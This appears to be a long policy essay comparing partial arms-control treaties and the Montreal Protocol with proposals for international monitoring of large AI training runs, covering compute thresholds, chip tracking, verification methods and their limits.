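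The 1987 limits made it profitable to replace CFCs. Dugoua reports that some manufacturers had begun research on substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little prospect of regulation. A binding timetable meant CFCs would become scarce, so a company with a good substitute would have customers.

Dugoua tested whether the treaty revived this research. She counted patents and scientific articles mentioning 14 promising substitutes and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to their earlier levels. A more cautious method gave increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

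For decades, chemists had known most of the molecules that could replace CFCs, but when companies endorsed the treaty, they still had to learn how to make them cheaply, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to them. Patents rose gradually after the Montreal meeting, whereas they should have jumped immediately and then fallen back if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Some writers argue that the treaty succeeded because companies already had substitutes when they endorsed it. They are partly right, because one substitute, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, and companies could make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully.

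The study's estimates include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 revisions and of national laws, so they cannot fully isolate the effect of the first agreement. But the rise in patents was already statistically clear in 1989, before the 1990 London meeting. The effect of the ozone hole is harder to separate from the treaty's, because the evidence linking the hole to CFCs in 1988 would have led companies to expect regulation with or without a treaty. Dugoua found a similar increase in patents for substitutes with no use in consumer products, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation but does not rule out fear of new laws.

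Large producers gradually came to have a stake in wider controls. DuPont, the biggest, announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, just after scientists had linked them to the ozone hole. The companies with the most CFC patents also tended to lead in patents on substitutes, so a ban could move their customers from one of their products to another. Once a company had paid to develop a substitute, cheap CFCs from competitors threatened its investment.

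Dugoua argues that the first limits made later cuts easier to agree on. Companies spent money to meet those limits, their research lowered the expected cost of going further, and governments could then accept stricter limits than they could have agreed to in 1987. The spray-can bans had no such effect because they required no new chemicals and did not restrict other uses.

Under the partial limits on CFCs, chemical companies moved their work to substitutes, which they would sell more of if governments banned CFCs altogether. The partial limits on nuclear testing, by contrast, moved tests underground and gave the weapons laboratories underground programmes to defend against a full ban.

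### HCFCs and HFCs

The substitutes also caused problems. Many were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. Tonne for tonne, they do 88 to 98 percent less damage to ozone than CFC-11. The parties called them "transitional" in London and required countries only to report them.

Two years later, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Copenhagen Amendment* (1992) capped richer countries' HCFC consumption from 1996 at its 1989 level plus 3.1 percent of their 1989 CFC consumption, which left some room for HCFCs to replace CFCs. The cap would fall to 35 percent of that total in 2010, 0.5 percent in 2020 and zero in 2030. In 2007 the parties brought the phase-out forward, so that developing countries too would stop nearly all production by 2030.

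Other companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer. But most HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was adding to global warming while it reduced damage to the ozone layer. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

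After seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 percent from baseline. Richer countries must reach their final limit by 2036 and developing countries by 2045 or 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The parties took almost 30 years from the first CFC limits to deal with this displacement, but they already had the reporting system, the fund and the regular meetings they needed.

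The treaty has some remaining gaps. The London Amendment exempted chemicals that factories use entirely as raw material for other products, and some of these escape into the air. The United Nations' *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimated that eliminating these emissions could help the ozone layer at middle latitudes recover almost four years sooner. The treaty also leaves out some short-lived chlorine compounds, such as dichloromethane, which now contribute about 4 percent of the chlorine entering the stratosphere. Still, human emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by almost 80 percent between 1987 and 2022.

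### Why ozone was easier than arms control

Young points out in *The success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol* that the treaty dealt with a few chemicals that a few companies made for a few uses, and that giving up fossil fuels is a much harder task. Because there were so few big producers and consumers, a small group of countries could start the treaty and still cover most of the problem. Unlike nuclear tests, CFCs were traded, so trade bans could put pressure on countries outside the treaty that wanted to buy them or sell goods that contained them.

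A government that secretly allowed CFC production might save its industry some money, but it would not gain a weapon that threatened its neighbours. The other parties could take years to find the source without risking their security, and they had no reason to start making CFCs in response. They could therefore accept much weaker verification than the United States demanded for a nuclear test ban.

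Substitutes turned out to be cheap, partly because of the treaty. Even with all these advantages, governments nearly failed to agree. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute and that President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents within his own administration.

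## Models and experiments on small first steps

Historians can only guess what chance a full test ban would have had if the 1963 treaty had been different. Economists and political scientists have built models of step-by-step cooperation, and other researchers have tested whether people offered a small measure lose interest in a larger one. In the models, a first step can lead to either momentum or complacency, depending on what changes before the next one.

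### How a small step could lead to a larger one

Two governments with no court to enforce their promises can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both sides do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Let *G* be the one-time gain from cheating, *L* the cheater's loss in every later round once cooperation ends, and *δ* the weight a government gives to the next round relative to this one, between 0 and 1. Cooperation can last if

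*G* ≤ *δL* / (1 − *δ*)

One argument for starting small is that a government unsure of its rival can risk a little, see whether the rival keeps its word, and risk more if it does.

This argument is weak for agreements limited to what the parties can verify. Even a government willing to cheat has good reason to comply if others would detect a violation at once. The Soviet Union obeyed the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which others could easily detect, but secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, so its compliance with the test ban was a poor guide to what it would do unobserved.

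A first step might also change *G* and *L*, so that a bigger agreement can hold later even if neither side trusts the other more. *A Theory of Gradual Trade Liberalization* (Staiger 1994) models this for tariffs. Each of two countries gains by taxing the other's goods, but both lose if both do it. Some workers in industries that compete with imports have skills that are useless elsewhere. A high tariff raises their earnings, which makes breaking a trade deal more tempting and the resulting tariff war less harmful. A modest tariff cut moves some of them into other jobs, where they may lose their old skills. Their government then has less to gain from a high tariff, so the two countries can sustain a deeper cut.

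*Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik, 1998) focuses on investments that exporters cannot easily recover if trade stops, such as building factories, adapting products to foreign standards and setting up sales networks abroad. If these investments are hard enough to reverse, free trade cannot hold at the start in the model, however much governments value the future. A smaller tariff cut can hold, and it encourages companies to invest more. A trade war would then hurt both countries more, so they can cut tariffs further, eventually to zero if their governments are patient enough. But the same investments make an agreement harder to start, because a country that specialises for a foreign market is easier to exploit.

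In both models, a small step builds momentum only if it causes a lasting change, such as chemical companies' investment in substitutes for CFCs. The four safeguards of 1963 worked against such a change. In Staiger's model, workers' old skills have to fade, but the safeguards preserved the weapons laboratories' skills. They also put new money into tests that a full ban would have ended.

### When compliance proves little

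Governments keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded that enforcement hardly mattered and that governments should concentrate on settling disputes, helping one another comply and sharing information. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

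They compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. A treaty's equivalent of difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 percent.

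Several of the partial arms agreements were shallow in this sense. According to the paper's figures, SALT II would have let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence that the parties would keep a demanding one.

Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They have a point about the 1987 limits, but the parties moved from halving CFCs to almost eliminating them within about five years, so a shallow start need not prevent a deep agreement. That history better fits the paper's narrower claim that deeper agreements usually need stronger enforcement, since the parties could use trade bans against countries outside the treaty.

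Rules on oil pollution from tankers illustrate what governments can gain by choosing something easier to check. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 they agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, a rule that was easier to verify and more demanding in practice. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

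### Starting with fewer members

In a 1998 paper, the same three researchers argued for starting small in a different sense, with a few keen members instead of a few restricted activities. Gilligan explains the reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* using 11 countries ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all 11 join and vote on a common limit, the sixth country's preference wins, but if only the first five join, the third country's does. The founders can therefore set a strict limit and admit other countries as they become willing to meet it.

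Gilligan shows that this result depends on every member accepting the same limit. In his example, four countries would each choose to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2. If a treaty includes all five and can set a different limit for each, total pollution falls to about 2.2 units. Excluding the biggest polluter leaves the total at about 3.5, partly because the other four then cut less. His model assumes that a treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts, so no invited country can stay out and benefit from the others' cuts.

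The Montreal Protocol could set different timetables for richer and poorer countries, so there was less need to leave any country out. A complete test ban sets the same limit of zero for everyone, which makes it harder to accommodate a reluctant government. But both models are about which countries join, so they don't show whether banning atmospheric tests first makes a ban on underground tests more likely.

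### Why inspections can stop an agreement

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have no plan to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack a base or how weak the host's other forces are.

Their model sets a minimum and a maximum for monitoring. Below the minimum, the inspected country would expect to get away with cheating. Above the maximum, the inspecting country would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always find a deal in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

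This helps explain why governments often limit only what they can see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted the inspections that wider limits would have required. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that British promises to defend it were worth little.

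Iraq had the same problem before the American invasion of 2003. It no longer had banned weapons, but inspectors could confirm this only with access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and American intelligence had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

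The negotiators of the INF Treaty eased this trade-off partly by asking for less access. The United States dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere", which its officials had decided they could not accept at American sites. It instead proposed access to one production plant, with a scanner that would not reveal the design of legal missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

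The last step to a full ban may also need the most monitoring, even though a total ban makes violations easier to recognise. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters much more when nobody else has any.

The trade-off does not explain every partial agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition is an obstacle mainly because governments will not accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. But in 1974 the United States could verify a limit far below 150 kilotons without inspectors, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration openly wanted to keep testing.

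### Does a small measure reduce support for a large one?

Boyer's figures show that Americans' fear of war fell sharply after the 1963 treaty, but they don't separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. Experiments can isolate the effect of a small measure by offering it to a randomly chosen group and not to others. The most relevant experiments are about climate policy.

In six experiments published in 2019, three American researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing them. With this nudge, electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable power unless they opted out. Participants could choose both policies. In some versions, the researchers instead asked about the two policies one after the other and varied the order.

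| Participants and design | Support for the tax alone or asked first | Support with the nudge available or asked first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same design | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, with the tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 people, varying the order | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, varying the order | 76% | 59% |
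| 379 people, varying the order | 70% | 60% |

The drops of 8 to 10 points were not statistically significant on their own at the 5 percent level, but every comparison went in the same direction. The pooled effect across the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small but clear. A retirement-savings nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged at 44 percent. A small measure therefore reduced support for a large one only when both addressed the same problem, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

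Participants generally thought the nudge would work at least as well as the tax. In the last experiment, when the researchers explained that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent and support for the nudge barely changed. People can evidently support a small measure without giving up on a large one if they understand how little the small one achieves.

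*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress* (2017), by the Stanford political scientist Seth Werfel, reports a similar effect from people's own behaviour. Werfel surveyed people in Japan during an energy-saving campaign that followed the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Stanford News (2017) reports about 12,000 respondents, and Scientific American more than 14,000. Those who reported their own energy-saving actions became less willing to support government measures, including a carbon tax, whatever their political views. Werfel thinks the questions made them feel they had already done enough.

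Later findings are mixed. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate* (2022) reports an experiment in the agricultural sector in which thinking about cheap ways to cut emissions lowered respondents' support for national climate policy. Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology became more concerned about climate change, but noted that there was little evidence on how changes in behaviour affect support for policy. Gao measured attitudes to climate change rather than support for policy, so the result does not directly contradict Werfel's. People may become more worried about a problem and still think they have done their share.

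*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. This framing may help, but the student radicals of 1963 saw the test ban as a first step and still turned to other causes.

These experiments make it more plausible that treaties lead to complacency, but they cannot show how large the effect would be. Participants made hypothetical choices in a few minutes, whereas a treaty affects opinion over years. Governments also have to satisfy generals and legislators, who may care little about the polls. More than half of the graduates in the 2019 study had worked in roles that influenced public policy, which is some evidence that expertise does not prevent the effect.

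Complacency after a treaty could also be harder to reverse than in the experiments. Participants overestimated the nudge's effect, so the researchers could restore support for the tax by correcting the mistake. The 1963 treaty did end most of the fallout, so accurate information about it would not have given people who cared only about fallout a new reason to want a full ban.

### A worked illustration

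A partial treaty can hasten or delay a full one, depending on how much support for the full treaty it removes and how fast it lowers the remaining obstacles. In an example with invented numbers, fear of fallout gives a full test ban 40 points of political support, and concern about new weapons gives it another 20. The political obstacles to the ban start at 100 points and fall as verification improves. Governments agree to the ban once the obstacles are no greater than its support.

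If they refuse a partial treaty, the cost has to fall from 100 to 60, which takes eight years at 5 points a year. A partial treaty ends the fallout and so removes 40 points of support, which means the cost has to fall by 80 points, to 20. The table shows what happens if the cost always falls by 5 points a year without the partial treaty but may fall faster with it.

| Yearly fall in cost with a partial treaty | Lowest cost that verification can achieve | Full ban if governments refuse the partial treaty | Full ban if they accept it |
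|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | Year 8 | Year 16 |
| 10 points | 0 | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| 16 points | 0 | Year 8 | Year 5 |
| Any | 50 | Year 8 | Never |
| Any | 70 | Never | Never |

With no improvement in the pace of verification, the partial treaty delays the full ban by eight years. If it doubles the pace, it costs nothing, and if it more than triples the pace, the full ban comes three years sooner. In general, for a starting cost *C*, support *s* from the concern that the partial treaty satisfies and support *u* from the other concern, the treaty avoids a delay only if it speeds up the fall in cost by a factor of at least

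(*C* − *u*) / (*C* − *u* − *s*)

Here that factor is 80/40, or 2. If fallout had supplied only 10 of the 60 points and concern about weapons the other 50, the factor would be 50/40, or 1.25. A partial treaty is therefore less risky when most supporters of the full ban have reasons that the partial treaty does not address.

The last two rows allow for objections that verification cannot resolve, such as a military that wants new weapons. If verification can lower the cost to 60 points but not to 20, governments can still get a full ban by holding out, but a partial treaty permanently prevents one. If verification cannot lower the cost even to 60, a full ban is impossible either way, and refusing the partial treaty only prolongs the fallout.

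A partial treaty can be worth accepting even if it delays a full ban. In the first row, governments that refuse the partial treaty get eight years of unrestricted testing and then eight years of a full ban, while those that accept it get 16 years of a partial ban. Over those 16 years, accepting is better if a year of the partial ban is worth more than half as much as a year of the full ban.

The example also assumes that people who are refused a partial treaty stay worried about fallout for eight years. If a war or another crisis cut that concern from 40 points to 20, total support would be only 40, and the full ban would not come until year 12. Accepting the partial treaty would then delay the ban by four years instead of eight.

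## Monitoring large AI training runs

The 1963 test-ban treaty covered the explosions that negotiators could detect from outside the testing country. For governments that want to control advanced AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the largest training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, usually on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Researchers measure its size in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule applies to a training run.

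Daley describes an agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored, but neither would have to shrink or cancel a run. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A joint secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips, and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match.

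Each government would have warning of what the other was building, which might spare it an expensive emergency programme after a surprise. Daley thinks this would appeal to both only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected to win the race outright would have little reason to announce its progress.

### What makes a large run visible

A large training run needs many advanced chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings with a great deal of power and cooling. *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

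*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably identify AI data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. One estimate is that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. It deserves the same caution as the seismic estimates of 1958, which relied on one underground explosion. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but this would be harder if a government tried to hide them.

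New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Analysts had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

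An inventory would also have to cover far more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity together probably use less than half of the world's AI total.

### From a threshold to a number of chips

The number of chips a run needs is

*n* = *C* / (*p* × *u* × *t*)

Here *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *p* is the peak speed of one chip, *u* is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same as an H100's, and assumes that *u* is usually between 0.15 and 0.35. The table assumes a *u* of 0.25, a 90-day run and one kilowatt of power per chip.

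| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Lowest limit in recent treaty proposals | 520 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI Act | 5,200 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | US reporting order of 2023 | 52,000 | 52 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Highest limit in recent treaty proposals | 520,000 | 520 MW |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 87,000 chips if they ran less efficiently, at *u* = 0.15, and about 37,000 at *u* = 0.35. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic both reduce these numbers. This arithmetic is faster but less precise, and Epoch AI says major laboratories now widely use it for training.

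Satellites could help a great deal in monitoring a threshold of 10²⁶, since a three-month run at that threshold would need about five times as much power as the smallest site they reliably detect. A run at the European threshold could fit in a site half the size of that smallest one, so a treaty using the European threshold would depend much more on chip inventories and inspectors.

A threshold as high as 10²⁷ FLOP would probably require far more declarations from the United States than from China. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. At the same efficiency, a training run of that size would take about 15 months at Horinger and about one month at Colossus 2.

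### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so they need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put it at two to six times, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a rough guess of about ten, with a plausible range of two to 50. The highest estimate, 60, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. Another way of combining the same data gives 16.

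The next table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | H100s needed for 90 days, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years 4 months | 13,000 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1,400 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 520 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 14 |

The last row is probably far too extreme. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this is right, a developer with few chips would get only part of the benefit. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across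 five orders of magnitude.

Copying an existing model's capabilities also takes less computation than developing them from scratch. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of the training computation.

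Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities. But the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10²⁶, which would keep the rules focused on the most advanced developers but exempt more models that would once have counted as dangerous. The European law allows changes but sets no automatic formula for them. A treaty would need something closer to the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, probably held more often.

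### What inspectors could check

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their judgement rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Daley's agreement requires less than many of the rules they consider, because it lets governments train what they like once they have declared it.

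Some checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in 2026, says governments could start this almost immediately if they agreed to give inspectors access. Inspectors could also confirm that chips were switched off, but that would not help verify an agreement that lets both countries keep using them.

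Finding out what a working chip has done is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of its work and shows that the unexplained time is too short for a large undeclared run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors examine 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If they can confirm 8 million, the remaining million could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the efficiency assumed above, which is safely below a threshold of 10²⁶ but above one of 10²⁵. To rule out a run above the lower threshold, they would have to account for about 95 percent of the site's time. They would also have to add up the unexplained time at every other site.

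Inspectors could check that the register is accurate by re-running a sample of the declared work. Neither government would hand its rival a valuable model, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and secure together. The operator of the original site would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The neutral centre would later use the string to confirm that it had received the same file, then run the agreed tests and release only the results.

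Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the available methods into six layers:

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some exist, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the amount of computation fits the declared total | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers for re-running work |
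| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available now, though outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But they expect that a determined government could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers depend on people, so they work badly if only a few loyal staff know about a violation.

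The reports differ on how long the technical work would take. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of research. New functions inside chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. He rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty are generally the least mature.

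Work published since then supports the slower estimates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured Nvidia chips to find out how much hidden computation a power meter could rule out. In the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden computation exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work under tight restrictions, the figure fell to about 6 percent. A power meter is therefore useful mainly in combination with much more intrusive checks.

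Existing laws have given governments little practice in verification. Ansari notes that neither the European Union nor the United States built an independent way to check the figures companies reported.

### What the threshold leaves free

An agreement on large runs would cover only a small part of the computing used to develop a new model. Before the final run, developers carry out many experiments, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 percent. Some experiments might be large enough that developers would have to declare them, but most of this work could continue undeclared.

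After the main run, developers train models further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Whether this training counts towards the threshold depends on how the negotiators define a run. One recent proposal sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later-stage training. Discussions in Europe in 2025 suggested that regulators would treat a modified version of a large model as a new one only if the changes significantly affected its risks.

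Developers can also improve a model's results without another training run by using more computation when people use the model. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single copy can run on a few. If dangerous abilities required a great deal of computation during use, a large cluster might still be necessary, and inspectors might already be monitoring it. But a rule on training would not restrict running models on that cluster.

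Spreading a run across several sites would be a hidden violation, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, rather than a permitted alternative, like underground nuclear testing, because Daley's agreement would still require a declaration if the run's total exceeded the threshold. Since runs could be spread this way, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

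### Whether progress is moving outside the threshold

AI developers have already moved some effort to work that a training threshold would not cover. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. These gains come from both later-stage training and longer thinking, and the index cannot separate the two.

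Epoch AI thinks three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, all probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would put them below the European threshold.

Figures on computing capacity support the same conclusion, though less clearly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research and development took more than half of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and about half in 2025. The company's capacity more than quadrupled over that year, so its research computing still grew considerably, and much of the rest served more customers. Across the industry, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6 times. These industry figures measure how much work the chips could do, but not how developers used them.

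Developers are still doing large training runs. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Legal thresholds probably contributed little to the shift. The 2023 American order required companies only to report large runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European law adds duties such as risk assessments and incident reports, but these began to apply only in August 2025, almost a year after the first reasoning models. Dozens of models crossed the thresholds anyway. A company that kept a model small to avoid the rules would have no reason to say so, but the commercial explanation is stronger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports of disappointing returns from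 larger initial training runs, which many people thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 confirmed in February 2025.

Companies may also disperse their runs for practical reasons. Training has grown partly because runs last longer, and Epoch AI suggests that once runs stop getting longer, developers may spread training across more clusters.

A treaty would give developers further reasons to change their methods. MIRI warns that if inspectors watched only large data centres, governments tempted to cheat would have an incentive to use smaller ones. The incentive should be weaker under Daley's agreement than under a cap, because developers could still carry out any run they were willing to declare, and only those that valued secrecy would gain much by avoiding the monitored centres.

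### How far the comparison with underground testing holds

American weapons laboratories were already testing underground before the 1963 treaty, at about the same rate as they did afterward. Similarly, AI developers are already making progress in ways that a training threshold would not cover. An agreement based on such a threshold could leave out much of what matters even if it did not push developers toward those other methods.

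The 1963 treaty reduced fallout even though weapons work continued. An agreement on training runs would have no comparable benefit. A model that can help design a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer used one enormous run or a smaller run with better methods. Daley's agreement would be valuable mainly for the warning it gave, and that warning would become less complete as more progress came from sources other than large training runs.

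Advances in weapons design also didn't change what counted as a test in the atmosphere. A compute threshold is more like the 150-kilotonne limit of 1974, because developers can learn to get the same result from a smaller training run. Daley calls training computation a warning sign that governments can use for now, and expects that they will have to change what they monitor.

The biggest difference from nuclear test bans may be how verification changes over time. Seismologists became much better at identifying underground explosions after 1963, which made a full ban easier to verify. Tools for monitoring AI should also get better, but the training runs that inspectors need to find may shrink faster than the tools improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and watching known ones should stay effective longer, because they depend less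 on the size of a site. Delay could therefore make a comprehensive agreement on AI harder to verify.

AI inspectors do have one advantage over nuclear test inspectors, because a large training run lasts for weeks, while a nuclear explosion is over before anyone can detect it. They might therefore discover an undeclared run before it produced a model. They would have to act quickly because, as Barnett points out, the owner of a finished model may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even after deleting them all.

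The agreement could also make a comprehensive one somewhat easier to reach later. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments would need largely the same chip inventories and monitoring systems to slow AI development as to halt it. The 1963 treaty, which had no inspectors or shared monitoring stations, left much less for a later agreement to build on.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

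Daley notes that inspectors looking for undeclared runs would also learn how often a laboratory experiments, how reliable a country's computers are, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the government could mobilise its chips. The same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. This is a form of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Daley thinks AI could make it self-reinforcing.

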